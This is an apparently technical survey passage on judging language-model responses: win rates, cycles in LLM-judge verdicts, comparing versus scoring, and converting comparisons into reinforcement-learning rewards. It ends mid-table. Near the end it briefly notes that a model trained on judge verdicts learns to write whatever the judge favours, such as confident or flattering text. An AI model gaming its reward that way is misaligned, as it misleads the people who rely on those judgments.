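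Training a model to imitate winning responses has a lower ceiling. Let $W$ be a response's win rate against the starting model's outputs. If both responses in each pair come from that model, a perfect imitator of the winners has a win rate against it of

$$0.5+2\operatorname{Var}(W),$$

averaged over prompts. If a model writes R1 to R4 equally often, and a response that meets its own copy gets half a win, this comes to 0.53. Always writing R2 would achieve 0.70.

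#### Why optimisation may still fail

In experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, RLHF fell well short of the win rates that its objective should have allowed. Zhang and Ranganath had a judge model supply all the preference labels and measure the final win rates, which let them test whether errors in the learned reward model caused the shortfall. Replacing the reward model with the judge made the results worse, so the shortfall evidently had another cause.

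They then tried 72 combinations of dataset, $h$, penalty strength and source of preferences. Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, so some runs made the model worse. No choice of $h$, penalty strength or preference source was reliably best. The best predictor of a high win rate was how far training had reduced the loss, which suggests that the algorithm often failed to find the optimal policy for its objective.

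Zhang and Ranganath conclude that RLHF has the better objective but DPO and imitation are easier to optimise. They recommend running methods like RLHF several times with different random seeds. Their evidence comes from one small model trained with PPO, so the gap may be smaller with other models or algorithms.

### The win rate as a quantile

Suppose a judge ranks responses consistently, so that each response has one quality score and the higher score always wins. A response's win rate against a reference model is then the share of that model's outputs that it beats. If it beats 85% of them, its win rate is 0.85 and its score is at the 0.85 quantile of the model's scores.

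*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) uses this quantity as a reward, counting a tie as half a win, and shows that the average reward over a policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the reference model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) notes that developers can estimate the quantile from a fixed set of reference outputs generated once. With 20 outputs, an estimate of a true quantile of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.08.

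Quantiles put all prompts on the same scale. A reward model might give scores between 2 and 3 on one prompt and between −5 and 9 on another. If there are no ties, the quantiles of the reference model's own outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on both prompts. Their average is one half, as in a group, but a policy's average quantile can rise as the policy improves.

The even spread also removes an obstacle in the derivation of DPO, where nobody could compute the term $Z(x)$. If the reward is the quantile $u$, then

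$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1),$$

which is the same for every prompt. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use this result to train a policy on single responses instead of pairs. They argue that pairs discard useful information. If both responses are better than what the policy currently writes, a pairwise loss may still make one of them less likely.

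The best possible win rate under a KL penalty follows from the same formula. It is

$$\frac{1}{1-e^{-1/\beta}}-\beta,$$

or about 0.58 for $\beta=1$ and 0.90 for $\beta=0.1$, whatever the prompt or reference model.

A win rate matches a response's quantile less exactly when the judge's verdicts are uncertain. If the best of 100 responses beats each of the others with probability 0.80, its soft win rate is only 0.80, even though it ranks first. Hard win rates based on many votes come closer to quantiles. If the judge's preferences don't form a consistent ranking, win rates can't be read as quantiles at all.

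### How verdicts can form a cycle

In a consistent ranking, if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. Verdicts that break this rule are non-transitive, and they can form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A judge can produce such a cycle if it compares three answers in pairs on clarity, accuracy and detail, and each time picks the one that is better on at least two of these.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
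|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | X | Y | Z |
| Accuracy | Y | Z | X |
| Detail | Z | X | Y |

A judge may find that response X beats Y on clarity and detail, Y beats Z on clarity and accuracy, and Z beats X on accuracy and detail. Each verdict is reasonable, so the cycle doesn't prove that the judge made a mistake. Three readers, one who cared only about clarity, one only about detail and one only about accuracy, would produce the same cycle by majority vote.

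All three answers have a hard win rate of 0.5. Adding a slightly worse copy of Z, which loses to Z but otherwise has the same results, raises Y and Z to 0.67 and lowers X to 0.33. Near-copies can therefore distort hard win rates too.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if no response beats all the others, there must be a cycle. If every response loses to some other, we can keep moving from each response to one that beats it, and we must eventually return to a response already reached. Even when one response beats all the others, there can be a cycle among the rest.

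Preferences can be inconsistent without forming a cycle. The labels in the running example are transitive, but no set of Bradley–Terry strengths fits the probabilities.

### Non-transitivity in language-model judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured both kinds of inconsistency on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions that developers use to compare language models. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one baseline model, so its ranking depends on transitive preferences. They compared 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, and averaged each judge's preference probabilities over both response orders.

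For groups of three models, they counted the instructions on which the verdicts were non-transitive. They also calculated how far each preference probability was from the value the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two pairs. The table gives the share of non-transitive instructions for four groups.

| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
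| Large, then small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Both small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for every pair among three models would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much better. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent, and was least consistent when all three models were close in quality.

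#### How the baseline changed the ranking

Averaging over all instructions removed the cycles between whole models, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo, also one of the models tested, had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore predict a win rate of 0.68 for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the measured rate was 0.72.

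When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two of these rankings. Some of these changes are probably noise. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a win rate can have a standard error of nearly two percentage points, which is enough to swap the ranks of two closely matched models.

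#### The part played by position bias

Position bias explains much of the non-transitivity, but not all of it. Xu and colleagues split the instructions by whether swapping the responses changed the judge's favourite for at least one of the three pairs. Non-transitive verdicts were much more common when the order mattered, as it did on more than 96% of instructions for GPT-3.5-Turbo. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that its criteria may shift between comparisons when responses are similar in quality.

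Averaging over both response orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random. It slightly increased non-transitivity for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because that model's preferences often cancelled out to nearly 0.5. Step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity, and allowing ties made both problems worse. A checklist of criteria helped slightly.

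Both judges date from 2023. The order of the responses hardly affected the best judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026, so those judges would probably produce fewer cycles.

#### Comparing every model with every other

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other in a round-robin and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the preference probabilities. They tested this method by comparing its ranking with human votes on Chatbot Arena.

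| Ranking method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| One baseline, adjusted for length | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round-robin, adjusted for length | 96.4% | 86.3% |

The round-robin improved agreement with people, but correcting the judge's preference for long answers improved it much more. A tournament that matches models of similar strength needs fewer comparisons and worked almost as well as the full round-robin.

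The Bradley–Terry model can't represent a cycle, so the remedy doesn't make the judge's preferences consistent. Because every pair of models met equally often, the fit ranks them by their soft win rates, as the Borda rule would. The remedy helps by averaging over 19 opponents instead of relying on one, but the ranking can still change when a model joins or leaves the tournament.

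## When comparing is more reliable than scoring

Studies that disagree about whether comparing is more reliable than scoring often measure different things. A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict each time, and accurate if its verdicts match a standard, such as the choices of human readers. It is resistant to bias if irrelevant features, such as a confident tone or extra length, don't change its verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of language-model judges, treats accuracy and resistance to bias as separate parts of reliability and tests them in separate experiments.

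A judge can have some of these properties without the others. One that always picks the longer response is perfectly repeatable, but anyone can make a response win by padding it. One that gives every response 7 out of 10 is repeatable and fully resistant to manipulation, but it is useless for choosing between responses.

Repeatability also depends on keeping the prompt wording and the judge the same. In a ten-task test, Yagubyan reworded the comparison prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. The two judges in that study agreed on the winner in only 76% of tasks.

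### What cancels in a comparison

A common argument for comparing is that it removes a judge's overall harshness or leniency. Suppose that a judge gives response $i$ the score

$$S_i = q_i + a + e_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the response's quality, $a$ is an offset shared by all responses to the prompt, and $e_i$ is an error specific to this score. A harsh judge has a negative $a$. When the judge compares two responses directly, its harshness applies to both, so it makes no difference.

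But the offset also disappears when someone subtracts one score from another:

$$S_i - S_j = q_i - q_j + e_i - e_j.$$

GRPO removes the shared offset by subtracting the group's average from every reward, so the offset is no reason to prefer comparing over scoring within a group.

Comparing two responses is more reliable than scoring them when the scores would come from different judges. If a lenient person gives one response a 7 and a strict person gives the other a 6, you can't tell from the scores which response is better. This is a common problem with human ratings, but a developer can avoid it by having one model score all the responses with the same prompt.

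Comparing can still be more reliable than scoring within a group, for three possible reasons. It may pick up differences too small to change a score. A judge that reads both responses in one call can hold them to the same standard, while its standard may drift between separate calls. Comparisons may also contain less random error.

### How much noise a comparison can have

Suppose that the errors in two separate scores are independent and each has variance $\sigma_s^2$. The difference between the scores then has an error variance of $2\sigma_s^2$. Suppose also that a direct comparison picks the response that seems better after adding one error, with variance $\sigma_p^2$, to the true difference in quality. If the errors are normally distributed and the better response leads by $\Delta$, the chance of picking it is

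$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_s}\right)\ \text{by scoring},\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_p}\right)\ \text{by comparing},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparing is more accurate if $\sigma_p^2 < 2\sigma_s^2$.

If the true difference between two responses is 5 points and each score has a typical error of 5 points, scoring picks the better response 76% of the time. A direct comparison with a typical error of 5 points would pick it 84% of the time, and one with a typical error of 10 points only 69% of the time. A comparison can therefore have a somewhat larger typical error than a single score and still pick the better response more often than scoring does.

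The factor of two applies only to errors that the scores don't share. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the threshold falls to $2(1-\rho)\sigma_s^2$, because the shared part cancels in the subtraction. With a correlation of 0.5, a comparison has to be less noisy than a single score to be more reliable than scoring.

This model covers only the choice of a winner. A winner label doesn't show how far apart two responses are, so estimating their qualities from comparisons is harder. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) analyse this problem for $d$ items and a large number $n$ of answers, spread evenly over the items or pairs. They calculate the average squared error that the best method would have in the worst case. For scores it is

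$$\frac{d\,\sigma_s^2}{n},$$

and for comparisons it lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_p^2}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_p^2}{n}.$$

The number $\kappa$ is at most ¼, and it gets smaller as the possible differences in quality grow relative to the noise. Comparisons between very unequal items provide little information because the same item nearly always wins.

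Both errors shrink in the same way as the number of answers grows. A follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), states that the better format depends on the noise levels and the range of qualities, but not on the number of items or answers.

The rule is hard to apply because the bounds are far apart. For the 2014 theorem to guarantee that comparing is better, a comparison must have less than 1/80 of the error variance of a score, since $5/\kappa^2$ is at least 80. For it to guarantee that scoring is better, a score must have less than 1/5,000 of the error variance of a comparison. Most realistic cases lie in between, so developers have to measure which format works better.

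### People comparing and people scoring

Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest that people don't compare two things by first scoring each in their heads. If they did, asking for scores would never be worse than asking for comparisons, since anyone can turn scores into an order but not the reverse.

The researchers ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task went to 100 workers, who either gave a number for each item or picked the item with the larger number in each pair. The researchers turned each worker's numbers into comparisons between consecutive items, counting a tie as half an error. The table shows error rates and median completion times.

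| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
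| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster than scoring and had a lower error rate in every task. A worker's overall tendency to guess high or low can't explain the lower error rates, because the researchers compared each worker's numbers only with that worker's other numbers. Some of the time saved probably comes from workers giving one answer per pair instead of one per item.

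The benefit of comparing varied greatly by task. Workers who estimated distances in miles ordered them little better than by guessing, but those who compared distances did well. The difference was smallest for the tagline task, which is the most like judging open-ended responses. The tagline and search tasks had no right answers, so the "errors" in their rows measure disagreement between workers rather than inaccuracy.

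Shah and colleagues also estimated the actual quantities from the answers of five randomly chosen workers, and repeated this 100 times for three tasks. Comparisons gave a more accurate order than scores in all three. For distances, the order estimated from comparisons had a Kendall correlation of 0.55 with the true order, while the order from scores had a correlation of 0.09. Comparisons gave clearly better estimates of the quantities only for distances, where the squared error was 0.17, compared with 0.33 for scores. For spelling mistakes, the squared error was 0.36 for comparisons and 0.35 for scores.

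These workers weren't experts, and most of the tasks had numerical answers, so the results may not carry over to judging essays or advice. Other research suggests that the format also changes people's apparent preferences about text. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Bansal, Dang and Grover that found inconsistencies between the preferences inferred from ratings and from rankings, for both people and language models. These inconsistencies don't show which format is closer to what people really prefer.

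### Real differences that scores hide

Landesberg's experiments with GPT-5 test whether comparing responses reveals differences that scoring them misses. They use 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses of broadly similar quality from Llama models. The reference standard is a quality score stored with each response, which Landesberg takes as given.

The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a judge achieves:

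$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{judge's average}-\text{random average}}{\text{best possible average}-\text{random average}}.$$

If four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, choosing at random gives an average quality of about 0.74, and always choosing the best gives 0.90. A judge whose choices averaged 0.78 would recover about 24% of the difference.

Landesberg found that GPT-5's separate scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the standard over all responses, but only 0.27 for differences between responses to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts. That variation raises the overall correlation but cancels out when the judge chooses between responses to one prompt. Recovery was only 21.0%, and GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time.

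For 7,000 pairs, Landesberg collected both separate scores and a direct comparison from GPT-5.

| | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the standard, leaving out ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with the standard, counting ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally, where its comparisons were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. The comparisons were more accurate when the difference between the responses was larger, rising from 66.3% for the smallest differences to 94.1% for the largest. The figures in the table are slightly inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response that was easy to spot.

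#### Why a longer scale doesn't solve the problem

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, but this doesn't fully explain the ties. Landesberg estimated the effect of using fewer values while keeping the judge's noise the same. Going from 100 values to 20 reduced recovery only from 57.3% to 54.9%, while going to five reduced it to 40.8%. Twenty values would therefore be enough if the judge spread its scores over them. GPT-5 probably gave most responses to the same prompt one of only a few scores.

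Wang and colleagues also tested separate scores in their work on token probabilities, with similar results. When they replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's tie rate on RewardBench rose from 17% to 20%. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 35% to 24%, which is still high for a scale with 99 values.

They solved this by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by probability. If a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to a score of 8, the usual method records a 7, but the weighted average is 7.4. On the RewardBench pairs that GPT-4o had scored equally on the 9-point scale, these averages identified the better response 72% of the time. The judge could evidently tell many of these responses apart, but recording only the most likely score lost that information.

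Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0% with ordinary scores, 88.0% with averaged scores and 90.5% with comparisons. On MT-Bench the figures were 80.5%, 83.2% and 85.9%. The averaged scores, which are finer, closed between half and two thirds of the gap between ordinary scores and comparisons. This gives a rough idea of how much of the advantage of comparing comes from finer resolution.

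Breaking ties by averaging repeated scores worked less well. Landesberg scored each response to 500 prompts five times and averaged the results. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Random variation between runs probably decided many of the former ties.

### Seeing both responses in one call

If comparing helps mainly by keeping the standard constant, a judge should also do better when it scores both responses together than when it scores each separately. Wang and colleagues tested this too. The table shows accuracy without written reasoning, where each score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For the two formats that show both responses, the researchers also averaged over both orders of the responses.

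| Judge | Test | Scored separately | Scored in one call | Asked for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 83.2% | 86.8% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 79.3% | 76.8% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 81.5% | 81.2% | 76.5% |

Scoring both responses in one call clearly helped only GPT-4o on MT-Bench. The smaller judge did best with separate scores and worst when it had to name a winner. Written reasoning raised the accuracy of its comparisons to 74.2% and 80.0%, but its separate scores were still more accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that only a stronger judge can benefit from seeing both responses together.

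A pointwise judge can also get some of the benefits of comparison from comparisons made beforehand. In *SCAN*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) first had a judge compare answers from three other models to the same prompt. The judge listed the differences that mattered, weighted them, and then used the list to score new answers one at a time, with an already scored answer as an example. The researchers tested the method on 636 pairs with human verdicts, using DeepSeek-R1 as the judge.

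| What the pointwise judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A general scoring prompt | 56.9% |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 61.3% |
| Criteria from comparing three answers by one model | 59.7% |
| Criteria from comparing answers by three models | 64.7% |
| The same criteria and a scored example | 69.6% |

The criteria produce a weighted total of up to 300 points, so finer scores may explain part of the improvement over the general prompt. Finer scores are less likely to explain the rise from 61.3% to 69.6%, since all the versions in that comparison use weighted criteria. That rise probably came from giving the judge information about how answers to the prompt tend to differ, and a fixed example to measure against. With the full method, GPT-4.1 improved from 61.2% to 72.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 59.6% to 74.5%. But on RewardBench 2, where the judge must pick the best of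 several answers, DeepSeek-R1 gained only about three percentage points.

### Choosing the best of four

Landesberg's results for pairs didn't hold in a test with four responses, where the judge either scored each response separately or compared all six pairs in a round-robin. Landesberg also simulated using only four of the six comparisons. The table gives recovery for each method.

| Judge | Prompts | Four scores | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
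|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Scoring did better with both judges and used about half as many tokens as the full round-robin. This is surprising because a round-robin bases each response's result on three comparisons, which should reduce noise.

Position bias may have affected the results, because the judge made only one call for each of the six pairs and so saw each pair in only one order. Ties from counting wins are another possible explanation. If three responses beat each other in a cycle and all beat the fourth, the three tie with two wins each.

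Chance could also explain the difference. Recovery for GPT-5's separate scores was 79.8% on these 40 prompts but 21.0% on the full set of 5,000. For GPT-4.1-mini's separate scores, it was 26.2% here and 43.6% in another of Landesberg's tests, which had about 500 prompts. Because recovery varies this much between samples, we can't tell whether a difference of 11 or 14 percentage points is real. Using four comparisons also gave better results than using all six, which is hard to explain unless it was chance or the extra comparisons made the results worse.

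In a larger test, however, comparing did better than scoring. Landesberg ranked the four responses to each of 3,741 prompts by the Borda rule, using whatever comparisons were available. Recovery was 51.3%, compared with 20.7% for separate scores, and the judge picked the best response on 40.8% of prompts, compared with 31.8%. But almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons, so some responses had fewer chances to win than others. Landesberg calls the result exploratory.

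These tests are weak evidence that scoring is better for groups of four, but they are a good reason to test a judge on groups of the size it will have to rank. The choice of judge may matter more than the format. In the test with about 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a recovery of 69.4% when it scored responses separately, which was higher than GPT-5's recovery when it compared responses directly on the easier task of choosing between two.

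### Irrelevant features

Landesberg measured accuracy, whereas Tripathi and colleagues studied resistance to irrelevant features and came to the opposite conclusion about which format is better. The features were assertiveness, prolixity (denser and wordier language) and sycophancy (a flattering or overly agreeable tone). The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They either compared two responses in both orders, with ties allowed, or scored each response from 1 to 7.

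In one experiment, the researchers recorded which of two MT-Bench responses each judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing response to add one of the features, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged, including any errors. The table shows how often the judges switched to the rewritten response, averaged over the four models.

| Added feature | Comparing | Scoring |
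|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Prolixity | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Sycophancy | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The larger models weren't reliably better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama switched in 37.8% of its comparisons and the 3-billion-parameter one in 32.8%.

A switch is not necessarily a mistake. MT-Bench prompts are open-ended requests for help, and some readers may prefer a politer or more confident answer. Some switches may also come from the rewording itself, regardless of which feature it adds. Tripathi and colleagues say that this experiment measures changes in a judge's behaviour, not its accuracy.

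#### Responses of equal quality

Their other dataset has a checkable standard. Each of its 400 prompts contains a question and three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting and used software to check whether the responses followed the rules. In each pair, both responses followed all three rules and one had an added feature, so the right verdict was always a tie.

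| Judge | Ties when comparing | Ties when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

When comparing responses, the judges nearly always named a winner, although the instructions explicitly allowed a tie. The scoring column probably refers to whole-number scores, because the probability-weighted averages that Tripathi and colleagues also describe would rarely be exactly equal.

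A judge that gave every response a 7 would get a perfect result in this test, so the ties alone don't show that scoring is accurate. The researchers also paired a response that followed all three rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. Without an added feature, judges usually identified the better response whether they scored or compared, especially when the other response broke several rules. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate if it broke only one or two rules. Scoring accuracy hardly changed, so the judges' scores did reflect a real fault.

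#### Effects on a ranking of models

Tripathi and colleagues then used these judges to rank six models on MT-Bench. When they made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models climbed sharply in the ranking from comparisons and moved less in the ranking from scores. But although the ranking from scores was harder to manipulate, the original version had a serious error. It placed GPT-4 among the three lowest-ranked models, below Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model.

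The study covers three features and four open models, and the judges didn't write out their reasoning before judging. Its results are most convincing for tasks like following instructions, where a separate check can show that a feature is irrelevant.

### Responses that only look better

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested the same judges on ordinary and misleading pairs, and found that comparing did better on one kind and scoring on the other. The misleading pairs were the 319 adversarial examples in LLMBar, where the worse response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. One prompt asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better response describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, while the other lists many uses of AI in different fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the list for its breadth and overlooked the request for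 a single example.

The table compares accuracy on these pairs with accuracy on 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench. In both tests, each score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, scoring | Misleading pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
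| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

Every judge was more accurate when scoring the misleading pairs and when comparing the ordinary ones. When comparing misleading pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the right response less often than chance, so the superficial appeal of the wrong response must have influenced its choices. On the misleading pairs, comparing was 16 percentage points less accurate than scoring for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 2 points less accurate for GPT-4o. Stronger judges are apparently better at noticing a broken instruction when comparing responses, even if one is superficially attractive.

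On MT-Bench, which also contains ordinary pairs, GPT-4o was 52.3% accurate when scoring responses and 69.4% accurate when comparing them. This gap is much larger than the one on RewardBench, probably because Jeong and colleagues used plain whole-number scores on MT-Bench, which produce more ties.

#### Reading separately before comparing

Judges sometimes identified a response's fault and chose that response anyway. Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain its comparisons, and they read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weakness of the response it chose.

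The researchers' remedy, PrePair, has the judge assess each response in a separate call, then read both assessments and pick a winner. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%, and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4o, which had less room to improve, went from 85.9% to 86.2%. Asking for both assessments in a single call helped much less, leaving GPT-4o mini at 68.7%. The benefit therefore comes mainly from assessing each response without showing the judge the other one.

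PrePair lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the ordinary pairs in MT-Bench from 67.2% to 64.1% and GPT-4's from 67.9% to 65.3%, while the other two judges' accuracy hardly changed. It also needs an extra call for each response, although a developer can reuse the assessment when the same response appears in several pairs.

### How the results fit together

Much of the disagreement arises because coarse scores leave out small differences. Suppose a judge's impressions of R1 and R2 are worth 7.3 and 7.1 points, but it gives whole-number scores. Both responses get a 7, while a direct comparison picks R1. If R1 really is better, the comparison has found a difference that the scores hid, as in Landesberg's pairs.

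Now suppose someone rewrites R2 in a more confident tone, which raises the judge's impression of it to 7.4. When comparing the two responses, the judge switches to R2, but when scoring them, it still gives both a 7. Tripathi and colleagues saw this pattern. If R2 had also broken an instruction and was worth only 5 points, a confident tone wouldn't make up the difference in either format.

Rounding hides some small differences and exaggerates others. For example, impressions of 7.4 and 7.6 become scores of 7 and 8. If two responses are 0.2 points apart and their position on the scale is random, they get different scores about one time in five. Coarse scoring is therefore an unreliable way to filter out small differences, because chance, rather than relevance, determines which ones remain.

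Coarseness can't explain every result, because scoring still did better on the misleading pairs when Jeong and colleagues used averaged scores, which seldom tie. A more likely reason here is that a judge with only one response has little to measure it against except the instruction. When the judge has two, it can favor the list of AI applications over the vacuum cleaner because the list seems more impressive, without checking either response against the prompt.

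Whether comparing or scoring is more accurate overall depends on how common misleading pairs are. If a developer's pairs were a mixture of the two kinds in Jeong and colleagues' table, comparing would be more accurate for GPT-4o as long as fewer than about 66% were misleading. The limit would be 59% for GPT-4, 43% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 29% for GPT-4o mini. LLMBar's adversarial pairs were designed to fool judges, so such pairs are probably much rarer in ordinary use. But they may become more common when a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, because the model being trained learns to write whatever the judge favours.

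A strong judge is usually more reliable when it compares two ordinary responses that differ in quality than when it scores each one separately. Separate scores are safer when the judge is small, or when the task has clear requirements that a well-written response might still fail. If many responses are equally good, a pairwise judge will mostly pick winners by style, so a developer has to decide whether style should count.

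Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few comparisons and a few scores on items with known values, then choosing the format with less error. The same approach works for a language-model judge if the test includes responses of equal quality and some that look better than they are. With only ordinary pairs, the test would probably favour comparing and fail to measure how easily a confident tone can change the verdict.

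## Turning comparisons into rewards for reinforcement learning

GRPO needs one reward for each response in a group, but a pairwise judge gives one verdict for each pair. Developers have tried three rewards: a winner label from one comparison, the probability of beating a reference response, and a win rate within the group.

### A win or loss against one response

The simplest method gives each response a single opponent. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, used it to train a model with 32 billion parameters on creative writing. Their algorithm, bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), draws one response at random from the group as the reference. A generative judge, which they had trained on pairs of texts, reads each response together with the reference and scores both from 0 to 10. The advantage of response $i$ is then

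$$A_i=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } S_i>S_{\text{ref}},\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the judge votes several times, a response must win every vote to get +1. BRPO uses these values as advantages, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation. Jia and colleagues argue that this works because the advantages average zero when the reference is random. However, the average is slightly negative by their formula, since the reference can't beat itself.

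They had considered using the best response from an earlier round as the reference, but the improving model would soon have outgrown it.

A random draw can also pick an unusually good or bad reference, and then nearly every response gets the same advantage. BRPO skips a prompt if

$$\frac{\left|\sum_i A_i\right|}{G}>0.6,$$

which in a group of 16 means that at least 13 responses have the same sign. If the judge ranked all 16 consistently, 7 of the 16 possible references would fail this test, so the filter could discard a lot of data.

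### The probability of beating a reference

A preference probability can show how clearly a response beat the reference. In the usual workaround that *RRC* describes, the model in training writes the reference $o_{\text{ref}}$, and the reward is

$$r_i=P(o_i\succ o_{\text{ref}}).$$

GRPO then normalises these rewards within the group.

If the judge reasons in writing first, sharpening pushes most of these probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the reward carries little more information than a winner label. Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect in a judge that labelled single responses after written reasoning. In their test, 42% of the judge's probabilities were below 0.1 and 46% were above 0.9.

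### The win rate within the group

The third method rewards each response with its hard win rate against all the others in its group, and GRPO normalises this reward like any other.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) used this reward to train an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, on groups of eight images. The generator's score on the paper's benchmark of how well images match their prompts rose from 61.3 to 69.5, compared with 63.6 after training on the best of three pointwise rewards. The pairwise judge was a different model from the pointwise ones, so the results don't isolate the effect of comparing images in pairs.

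*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward under the name Comparison-Based GRPO. The model reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up study. A small judge model, trained to predict which of two papers will receive more citations, compares every pair of proposals in the group.

Three other language models then compared the trained model's proposals with those of its untrained version, and the majority vote decided each winner. The trained 30-billion-parameter model won 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not learned from citations, the trained model won 73.0% of the time. A better judge therefore seems to produce a better model, although nobody has carried out the proposed studies, so their impact is unknown. The main experiments include no pointwise reward, so they don't show whether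 win rates work better than scores.

### The four responses as rewards

The table shows the advantages each method gives to the four responses in the running example. The first two rows assume that the judge always picks its favourite. In the next two rows, the reference is a copy of R1 or R4, and a response has a 0.50 chance of beating its own copy.

| Reward | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
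| BRPO, R2 as reference | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| BRPO, R3 as reference | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
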